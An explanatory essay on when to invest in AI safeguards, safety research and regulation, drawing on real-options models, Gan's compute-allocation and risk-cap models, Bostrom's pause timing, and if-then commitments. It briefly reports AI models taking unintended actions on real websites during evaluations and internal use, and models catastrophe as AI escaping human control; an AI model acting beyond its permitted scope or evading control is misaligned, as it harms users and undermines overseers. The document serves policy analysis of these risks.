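A government can get companies to build sooner by committing to a rule early. If the facility takes a year to build and opening a year late would cost $40 million, the developer should start before the vote only if it thinks the rule has more than a 79% chance of passing. An early commitment can raise the developer's estimate above 79% if the developer believes it, but German manufacturers' doubts about climate policy show that companies may not.

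Announcing the date of a decision but not its content can have the opposite effect, as in Stokey's model of tax reform.

A government that commits to a policy can no longer adapt it to what it learns. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives an example that can be applied here to a subsidy for secure facilities. A facility costs $60 million and earns its developer $10 million this year and $10 million next year. The government will pay a subsidy next year, and each dollar will cost the public $1 if the budget is healthy or $2 if it is tight, with equal odds. The government wants the developer to build now.

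| Subsidy if the budget is healthy ($m) | Subsidy if it is tight ($m) | Expected public cost ($m) | Developer's expected gain from building now ($m) | Developer's expected gain from waiting ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The government's cheapest plan is to pay the subsidy only when money is cheap. But the developer would then wait for the budget and build only if the subsidy came. To prevent this, the government has to promise a subsidy even in a bad year, which costs the public $15 million more and leaves the developer no better off.

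The extra cost arises because the government cannot make the subsidy depend on when the developer built. If it could pay only those who built this year, developers would gain nothing by waiting and the cheap plan would work. Certainty matters more for preparation such as training security staff, because an inspector would find it much harder to check when training began than when a secure site opened.

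With more than two periods, the best time to announce a policy depends on what a company gains by waiting one more period, aside from what it learns about the policy. If that gain grows over time, the government can announce the whole policy on a single date. If the gain shrinks, the best policy is more complicated, and companies invest later than they would if the government could reward early builders directly.

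In 1990, Congress had to weigh certainty against flexibility when it decided whether to limit HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. It warned that even the possibility of limits would discourage investment in substitutes and keep CFCs in use for longer. Congress set limits anyway, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. A promise not to limit HCFCs would have given DuPont the certainty it wanted, but it would also have kept chemicals on sale that Congress already knew to be harmful.

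## Should spending on AI safety research come now or later?

A secure facility starts protecting the models inside it on the day it opens, but research has no such start date. A method for catching a model that deceives its users reduces the danger of every later model on which it still works, so finding it earlier makes more models safer. But researchers who start too early may study a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. The readiness-date rule, which weighs the expense of an idle safeguard against the harm from a missing one, leaves out both effects.

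### What early work is good for

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared early and late work on threats to humanity's survival. His main argument for later work was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

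Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and training is useful for the rest of a career. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. He estimated that starting early might make work on growth or direction ten times as valuable. Some research also has to happen in stages, with each stage depending on the one before. He was least certain about this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

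Ord relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he recommended about a decade of recruiting, training and choosing priorities, with more technical research afterwards. The same reasoning leads to different advice if a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in November. A student who needs three years of training would be too late to help beforehand, and research on today's models would already be happening shortly before then.

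That forecast could be wrong by years. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan a portfolio of work for a wide range of dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at an early arrival also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later. Adapting is harder if AI comes earlier than planned. Building up AI safety research in China, for example, would probably take a long time, so starting late would be a disadvantage.

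### How fast should funders spend?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) turned Ord's question into a calculation for charities. In their model, one funder controls all the charitable money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest, to maximize the chance that AGI turns out well.

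- Money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.
- Research has diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much of it, and existing research loses about 3% of its value each year.
- Influence has steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in under three years. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it.
- Preparedness combines the two. The chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
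- The date of AGI is uncertain, and the user of the model supplies the probabilities.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their money each year, when funders were spending at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12% if the median date for AGI was 2040 and 25% to 35% if it was 2030. For a harder problem, the best rate was higher if AGI was close. It was lower if AGI was distant, because a patient funder could save until it could spend enough to reach the range where extra money helps most.

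The calculation is dated, because more than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt the following month. Cook chose the inputs and reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The recommended spending in a simpler model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never exceeded 5% a year, even with an early date for AGI. The choice of spending rate also mattered less than the gap in rates suggests, since the best plan usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending the investment returns and keeping the original sum.

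The model still gives a useful estimate of how much warning of AGI would help. If funders get six months' warning and can spend a tenth of their money in that time, the expected chance of success is 36% higher, in relative terms, than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it is 56% higher. The model allows for research being more productive during the warning period, when better AI tools would be available, but otherwise holds the returns to research constant.

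### Research under a cap on risk and a deadline

Safety research needs computing power as well as money, and AI developers use the same chips to serve customers and build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how a developer might divide its chips among these three uses in the period between the automated coder and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

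The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its monthly rate is:

rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use for a month.
- k is the danger of each step up in capability, and speed is the number of steps taken per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the rate, for the current model and every later one.

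The rate of catastrophe can be above 1 a month because it is an instantaneous rate rather than a probability. At full speed it ends at 1.2 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a whole month.

Half of the usual safety learning comes from studying models already in use, which takes no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power. Moving all the chips to safety research multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning overall only 2.7 times as fast.

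In the model, a government promises to keep the monthly rate below 0.0492 in total for three companies, or about 1.6% each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly research produces safety knowledge.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a rate of 2.82 a month even if development stopped there. That is 57 times the cap, so reaching the cap takes 5.8 halvings. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures). The original 18 months plus the permitted 12-month delay give a window of 30 months.

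If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum is 34.4 months and the government cannot keep both promises. It has to commit before it knows how productive the research will be, so it can promise only what it could deliver at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

| Lowest productivity the government cannot rule out, as a share of Gan's estimate | Least time needed (months) | Can it keep both promises? |
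|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 | Yes, and customers lose 4.1% of five years' services |
| 69% | 24.9 | Yes, and customers lose 13% |
| 60% | 28.6 | Unknown |
| 50% | 34.4 | No |

### Learn, then replay

The 17.2 months leave no chips for building stronger models, so a workable plan needs more time or more productive research. Gan plans to learn first, then follow the original development path a year late.

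For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its chips for safety research and does not advance its models. By the end of that period, its computing power has quadrupled. The capabilities research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start now takes an eighth, so the developer can follow the original path at the original speed and use the other seven-eighths for safety research. It finishes that path in month 30.

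If productivity is 69% of the estimate, the first year provides 2.8 halvings and the next 18 months provide 4.0, for a total of 6.8. That is one more than the minimum above because the final model is also dangerous to build, which doubles its rate. The plan meets the cap exactly in the last month.

The plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but the two figures are based on different assumptions about productivity. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, the plan leaves a 2% chance.

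Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose everything in the first two years and 13% of the value of five years' services. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling regardless, but a company with no sales for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for the chips. A plan under which customers lose less is easier to imagine. If the government can rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, the developer can learn for 7.5 months and then give 21% of its chips to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services, but still about half of the first two years', and an 8% risk remains.

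Gan's cap alone would provide little safety, since a rate of 0.0492 sustained for all 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does far better because its risk stays well under the cap until the end.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan says are not estimates. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40% chance if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treated that last case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, which means the research removes 8.3% of all later danger each month.

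The answer depends on the project's guess of 40%. If the guess had been 60%, research would remove only 3.6% a month by the same calculation. With the cap unchanged, the minimum time needed would rise from 17.2 months to more than 31, and the government could not keep both promises.

Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. In the model, a lower starting risk does not change which promises are possible, because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. If a government kept the same cap, a lower starting risk would make it easier to meet.

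The model also assumes that someone can measure the monthly risk and tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project itself says the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

### Who gives up the chips?

Any extra chips for safety research must come from customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources using the same model. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

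If all the extra chips for safety research come from those serving customers and the split never changes, safety research can have 14.8% of computing power instead of 5%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its chips on safety and cuts back to 5% by the middle of the capability range, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Customers lose less from early safety research because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then, and the knowledge gained protects nearly everything that follows.

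Taking the chips from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. It also delays the end of the period, when the chips used for capability research become available for other uses. If customers could then use almost all of those chips, they would lose a lot from the delay, so they should give up chips now instead. With these numbers, the answer changes when customers would get less than 63.5% of the chips afterwards.

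In the model, capability research should give up chips whenever its share is above 64%, because each point taken from a large share causes little delay. Real companies may already be above that threshold. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan cites, implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to research, free users and the company's own use, rather than to paying customers. Because that figure includes more than research, it overstates the research share and is suggestive at best.

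### When is a pause worth most?

Gan's first paper also covers when a developer should pause for 12 months to do safety research. Waiting could help because stronger models may make the research more productive, and because knowledge gained late has less time to go out of date. But a developer that pauses late has already faced some of the danger without the protection of that research, and it has to spend the year holding a more dangerous model.

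| How much more productive safety research becomes over the period | Share of early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Threefold | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| No change | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Threefold | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

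Tripling productivity barely matters on its own because an immediate pause already removes about 89% of the later danger. Even with both changes, waiting nine months to pause gains only about three percentage points. A cap on monthly risk can also rule out the best month to start the pause. With a cap of 0.15 a month and both changes, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the developer has exceeded the cap.

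Slowing capability research can do harm if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. In one of Gan's cases, restricting capability research to 7.7% of chips raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research produces no knowledge.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends pausing late. He counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom waiting is costly because many will die of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, the best delay in years is:

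delay = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

- p is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance.
- m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1 in 40, which stands for 40 remaining years of life.
- m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, developers should launch immediately. The table applies the formula to a 50% initial risk.

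| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay (years) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.8 |
| 10% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1.7 |

Slow safety research is not worth waiting for, and fast research soon finishes most of the job. The longest delays come in between.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the work, which he expects to bring a "safety windfall". In his model, progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. It can even be worth developing AGI faster to reach the windfall sooner.

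Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they make different assumptions about when an AI becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a developer can keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for a year with no added risk from it. In Gan's model, a strong AI is dangerous from the day it is in use, including inside the company. The unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October happened during evaluations and internal use, which favors Gan's assumption.

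Bostrom's answer also depends on whose interests he counts. He notes that his earlier work showed very long delays could be best for someone who also cares about future generations, if the delays lower the risk of extinction.

He warns that a badly timed pause can backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. Unused chips and better algorithms may also pile up during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In one of Gan's cases, faster development after an early pause lowers the risk slightly, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. That result assumes that doubling the speed of development at most doubles the danger per month, which people worried about a sudden jump would dispute.

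### How much better does safety research get?

Much of the disagreement about timing is about how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. A funder could spend a million dollars now or invest it and spend it in four years. With Cook and Corlouer's figures, the money grows to $1.39 million at 8.5%, while research done now keeps about 89% of its value over that time. Spending later therefore buys about 1.6 times as much useful research even if researchers are no more productive, but it buys nothing if AGI arrives first.

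| Increase in research productivity over four years | Chance of AGI within four years above which spending now is better |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Twofold | 68% |
| Threefold | 79% |
| Tenfold | 94% |

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. On that forecast, a funder should spend now unless it expects research to become several times more productive. This comparison leaves out diminishing returns, which are a reason to spread spending over time in any case. It also treats research productivity and the arrival of AGI as separate, although models that made research ten times as productive would probably mean that AGI was close.

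The best case for a large increase is that AI already speeds up related work, by a factor of 1.7 at Anthropic, according to an estimate by the AI Futures Project. The same tools can write code and run experiments for safety researchers. Gan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research over the past few years. Past research also becomes outdated quickly. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050.

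The 1.7-fold estimate covers AI progress in general, not safety research specifically, and faster experiments do not necessarily produce knowledge that makes a stronger model safe. Amodei also runs a company that gains from continuing to build AI, although he was arguing for slowing down.

The advantage may be smaller because there may be little time to use better tools. At full speed in Gan's model, the upper half of the capability range takes only the last three months. Even if safety research were three times as productive in those months, it would achieve at most nine months of research at the starting rate, compared with the 15 months available in the first half of the range. Stronger models also speed up capability research, by a factor of ten in the model, so unless someone slows development, the better tools arrive when little time is left to use them. Bostrom's windfall lasts only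 weeks to months at its fastest.

Gan's baseline arguably favors early work because it assumes that stronger models are ten times better at capability research and no better at safety research. In the paper on dividing chips, shifting safety research later relative to serving customers makes sense only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the period, and that alone is not enough. This threshold follows from assuming that AI services become ten times better and that customers value them by the square root of their quality.

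Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, at any level of AI capability. How much this matters depends on what a government is trying to do. A government that wants to promise both a cap on risk and a deadline needs to rule out low research productivity, and the more it can rule out, the less customers lose.

A government that only has to fix how developers divide their chips needs to know much less. Gan tested one fixed division against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety research does not also speed up capabilities, the fixed division came within 0.15 percentage points of the best one the government could have chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap was up to 5.9 points. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capabilities would have closed that gap, but learning whether it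 was weak would not.

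## Is there a middle course between building and waiting?

A developer unsure whether to build the facility now or wait for the vote can pay for a small part of it now and decide later whether to continue. Economists call this staged investment. The first payment buys information or shortens the later build.

Suppose again that the $100 million facility takes a year to build, the rule has an even chance of passing in a year, and each year of lateness costs $40 million. Starting the whole project today is worth $18.2 million, and waiting for the vote is worth $54.5 million. The developer could instead spend $10 million today on the site, the design and the parts that take longest to arrive, and spend the other $90 million only if the rule passes. That plan's value depends on how much time the $10 million saves.

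| Opening date if the rule passes | Value of the staged plan today ($m) | Chance of passing above which it beats waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months after the vote | 62.7 | 28% |
| 6 months after | 58.2 | 37% |
| 9 months after | 53.6 | 55% |
| 12 months after | 49.1 | never |

If the first payment saves nine months, the developer should build everything at once only when the rule is at least 99% certain. If it saves three months, the payment isn't worth making when the rule is 50% likely. Feasibility studies and planning committees are cheap but often save little time, so a developer should spend first on whatever takes longest.

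### Deploy, pilot or wait

A first stage can also provide knowledge. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that wants to use AI while AI keeps improving. This year it can deploy a full system, run a small pilot that earns no money but teaches its staff, or wait. A year later it sees how good AI has become and, if it piloted or waited, decides whether to pay for the full system.

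deploy = A × k × m − I + δ × A × (k + d) × [m + ρ × (average M − m)]

pilot = −c + δ × average of max(A × (k + ℓ) × M − I, 0)

wait = δ × average of max(A × k × M − I, 0)

- m is the quality of today's AI, and M is next year's, which nobody knows yet.
- k is the company's skill in using AI. Full deployment adds d to it, and a pilot adds ℓ.
- A turns skill and quality into money.
- I is the cost of the full system, and c is the cost of the pilot.
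- ρ is the share of AI's later improvement that an installed system picks up without a second payment.
- δ discounts next year's money.

The "max" means the company can decline to buy. The table scales Tewari's illustrative numbers so that the full system costs $100 million and would earn $40 million this year. The pilot costs $6 million and raises the company's skill by half.

| Average quality of AI next year (today = 1) | Value of waiting ($m) | Value of the pilot ($m) | Most the pilot is worth paying for ($m) | Share of later improvement a full system must pick up for deploying now to be best |
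|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.0 | −5.2 | 0.8 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 11 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 8.0 | 36.3 | 34 | 73% |

A pilot is better than waiting exactly when its lessons add more to the value of next year's decision than the pilot costs. If AI will barely improve, there is little to prepare for, so the lessons are worth far less than if it will improve a great deal. Rapid improvement also makes a system bought today outdated sooner. If next year's AI becomes harder to predict but the average forecast stays the same, piloting and waiting become more valuable, while the value of deploying now does not change.

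A safeguard's return is measured in harm prevented rather than earnings. A government could build a full testing program for today's models, start with a few people testing a few models, or wait. The small team is worth having if its lessons outlast the models it studied, such as how to get access to an unreleased model or draw out its best performance, rather than how to run one benchmark that soon saturates. But if today's models already do serious harm, a full program would prevent more of it in its first year, which weakens the case for starting small.

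The model assumes that companies always learn something from a pilot. Tewari did not estimate the numbers from real companies, so the condition for a worthwhile pilot is more useful than the figures. Tewari also works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

### Would anyone stop?

Building in stages helps only if the owner would really abandon the project after bad news. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that flexibility comes from being able to stop, and that splitting a large payment into smaller ones adds none.

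In the facility example, if the vote fails, the developer should write off the $10 million it has spent. But by then it has a site, a design and a manager whose career depends on the building, so it may spend the other $90 million anyway, on a facility with no other use. If the chance of that is more than 20%, the plan that opens three months after the vote is worth less than waiting.

Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why companies keep projects going. No result can prove that a project would still fail with more time and money. Executives with many projects can easily drop one, but the people running it usually know of no better use for the money. At one technology company, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that continued anyway. The remedy is to set a project's scope, deadlines and stopping conditions at the start, but a strict rule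 also ends projects that have failed at their original aim and found something better. Other scholars saw this as a matter of good management, but in a reply, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), the pair insisted that the trade-off is unavoidable.

Tests of AI models rarely give as clear a signal to stop as a failed vote does. A team that finds no dangerous capability has not shown that there is none, so it can always ask for another year. A government that wants to keep the option to stop should write down in advance which results would lead it to shrink the team. This matters less for monitoring than for construction, because a year of monitoring is useful in that year even if the program then ends.

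### A law as an option

Governments face a version of the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The early uncertainty is a reason to wait, but lead times and the risk of irreversible harm are reasons to start building sooner.

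A law can also come in stages. *Primary and secondary legislation* (Cave and Gibson, 2023) treats an act of parliament that lets ministers make detailed rules later as a real option. In its example, a policy has an even chance of gaining £100 million or losing £120 million, so on average it loses £10 million. Suppose a limited first law has a one-in-three chance of good early results. If the results are bad, the government stops and loses £10 million. If they are good, it gains £10 million and continues, with a two-in-three chance of gaining another £90 million and a one-in-three chance of losing £110 million. The staged policy gains about £4.4 million on average, although the paper gives £5.56 million.

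The stopping problem applies here too. Accountability is also a problem, because legislators barely check rules that ministers can make quickly. About 80% of the UK's detailed rules take effect unless Parliament objects within a fixed period, and the House of Commons last blocked one in 1979.

People who accept Collingridge's dilemma still disagree about what to do. Four positions on AI regulation each give up something different.

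### Keep the option to legislate

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, applies real options analysis to AI bills and counts the loss of flexibility against a new rule. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, because the US federal government already had more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

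Another AEI essay offers some historical support. It discusses early rules that required a man with a flag to walk ahead of each locomotive. According to the essay, people never learned how fast the machines could go, so more of them were harmed when the rules ended. This is one reading of one case, but it shows how a rule can keep people from learning what they need to improve it.

Rinehart counts what waiting preserves but does not estimate what is lost by it, and the value of waiting depends on both. Existing consumer law mostly deals with products that people already use, so it does little about the theft of an unreleased model. On risks to humanity's survival, he says that detection matters more than prevention. Detection needs testers with access to models, so his argument supports funding them.

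Waiting may not give a government the information it is waiting for. It can learn a lot without passing a law if companies cooperate, but Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* argues that the UK's plan to understand AI before regulating it is self-defeating, because organizations that buy AI cannot examine the underlying models.

Keeping the option to regulate AI later is different from banning regulation now. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An early version of the moratorium would have lasted ten years. Someone who wants to keep the option to legislate should oppose such a ban, because Congress would find it hard to undo.

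### Write rules that can change

Gibson and Tang (2025), in the Harvard working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also use real options but argue for more caution from policymakers, because some of the possible harm is near-existential and standard cost-benefit analysis handles such harm badly. They would treat regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as it watches the results.

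California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why flexibility matters. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of a model behind one of the best reasoning systems. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another act to correct the threshold, whereas a regulator could have updated it much faster.

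But when governments keep rules flexible, companies face uncertainty, as Rinehart points out. American coal plants put off scrubbers while courts considered the rules, and German manufacturers accepted a much lower carbon price in return for certainty. A rule that the government may revise at any time can make companies hesitate in the same way. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties also showed that revising a rule can penalize companies that prepared for it.

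Publishing the conditions for a rule change in advance would reduce this problem. Cave and Gibson describe laws that name the triggers for later rules, so that companies can watch the same evidence as the government. A developer could then start building a secure site as the evidence approached the trigger, without guessing what legislators would do.

### Build capacity now and hold back on rules

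Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have been bad at predicting technology, so detailed early rules tend to misfire. They cite a 1992 US law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they also argue that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

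Winter and Bullock propose preparing to regulate without regulating much. They want companies to report on their most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, security standards for model weights, and higher pay and faster hiring for government experts. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the US proposed and then dropped, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. Audits would cost more. Governments would bear most of the expense, and Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be justified a thousand times over, because the stakes rival those of the Industrial Revolution.

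Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that a program has a 5% chance of working. A $1 billion program pays for itself if success would raise the chance of the good outcome by 0.02 percentage points. A $100 billion program would have to raise it by 2 points. The argument therefore easily justifies a well-funded testing institute, but not every program with "some positive impact", because the impact may be too small to justify the cost.

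The argument from enormous stakes also doesn't help a government choose between programs, because the same stakes multiply the value of each one. Skilled people are often scarcer than money. If a government doubles its salaries and hires testers away from an independent evaluator, it spends more without increasing the total number of testers. Political effort is limited too, and a government that uses it on a minor reporting rule may have too little left for a licensing law. The argument is most convincing for training people, because training takes years and later funding cannot make up for a late start.

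Another objection is that building capacity creates pressure to regulate, because an agency that exists to find danger will find some. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but reply that reporting and testing powers do not lend themselves to abuse and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, partly because they think the US government was abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic.

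Nobody has measured whether testers would feel pressure to report dangers, but Adner and Levinthal's account of project managers gives some reason to expect it, since testers' careers would also be tied to their program. An unprepared government may also overreact, passing a harsh law quickly after an accident because nobody on its staff can say which parts would help. Giving testing and rule-making to different bodies would reduce the pressure on testers without making a hasty law more likely, because testers could then report that a danger was absent without closing down a regulator.

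The capacity this approach builds protects nobody until someone uses it, and that matters more if the recent forecasts are right. If automated AI researchers arrive in 2027, a government that begins hiring now may still be training its staff, and it will have no rules for them to enforce. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation can stop being enough, and that real rules may become necessary once the danger is close.

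### Bind early

Others want binding rules before the danger is clear. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay that first appeared in TIME, argues that one breakthrough could put human-level AI a few months of training away, and that the framework has to exist beforehand because no legislature could write a law that fast. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how other sectors are regulated and concluded that governments can set up and empower AI regulators in advance, then adjust their functions as evidence comes in.

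The risk of an early rule depends on what it requires. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants the UK to make testing before release compulsory. Most leading companies have already agreed to such testing in voluntary principles signed in Seoul, so the law would mainly enforce an existing promise, and little of it would become useless if AI developed unexpectedly. But a rule that prescribed a particular test could be obsolete within two years.

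An early rule also gives companies a reason to start work that takes a long time, as long as they believe the rule will last. But without people who can check whether a test was any good, companies can comply on paper without testing properly. Passing binding rules early therefore requires the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build, and their program depends on someone being willing to legislate when rules are needed.

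### Promises with a trigger

If-then commitments are meant to settle the dispute over timing by making safeguards depend on evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines them as promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development if those safeguards are missing.

In its main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a person with no special expertise through making and releasing a weapon that could cause mass casualties, with perhaps more than a 10% chance of success. The developer promises to release such a model only where determined users cannot get that advice, and to store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot store the model that securely, it must not keep it. People who disagree about whether or when this capability will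 arrive can both sign, because those who expect it soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model has reached the trigger, so developers use easier tests, such as answering expert questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the trigger, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close. Safeguards should therefore begin at a warning level some distance before the trigger. This method suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents, because those harms offer no obvious point at which to set a trigger.

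The distance between the warning level and the danger has to be longer than the time it takes to finish the safeguard. Suppose the warning level was set to leave 12 months at the expected pace of progress. If AI improves faster, the same distance lasts for less time:

| Pace of progress | Warning (months) | Unprotected time if the safeguard takes 6 months | If it takes 2 years | If it takes 5 years |
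|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 12 | none | 12 months | 48 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 | none | 18 months | 54 months |
| Three times as fast | 4 | 2 months | 20 months | 56 months |

The middle row matches METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Infrequent testing shortens the warning time further, since a developer that tests every three months may notice the signal three months late.

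The two right-hand columns are roughly the range for the most secure kind of facility. A developer that starts building only after the warning comes must either run the model without adequate protection or stop for a year or more while its rivals continue, so its commitment depends entirely on its promise to stop. A developer that has already secured a site, a design and the parts with long lead times is in the six-month column, and could keep its promise without losing much.

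### What became of the promise to pause?

In 2024, the published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all discussed holding back models whose safeguards were not ready. Under OpenAI's framework, a model still rated "critical" after safeguards could not be developed further. Google DeepMind's framework did not yet match specific safeguards to specific capabilities.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development. Anthropic argued that some promises make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that stopped alone might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. The policy now recommends RAND's security level 4, the second highest, for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it unilaterally. Anthropic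 did not lower its existing safeguards, and it added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals.

In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy took responsibility for the changes and said some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises were worthless.

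This change fits the table. A promise to stop alone for a year or more is hard to keep, and it gets harder as the trigger approaches. The Carnegie Endowment had anticipated this and suggested escape clauses that release a company when a rival without similar safeguards is about to overtake it. It also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing and would eventually need the force of law. So far, California and New York require developers to publish their safety policies but largely let the companies decide what to promise in them.

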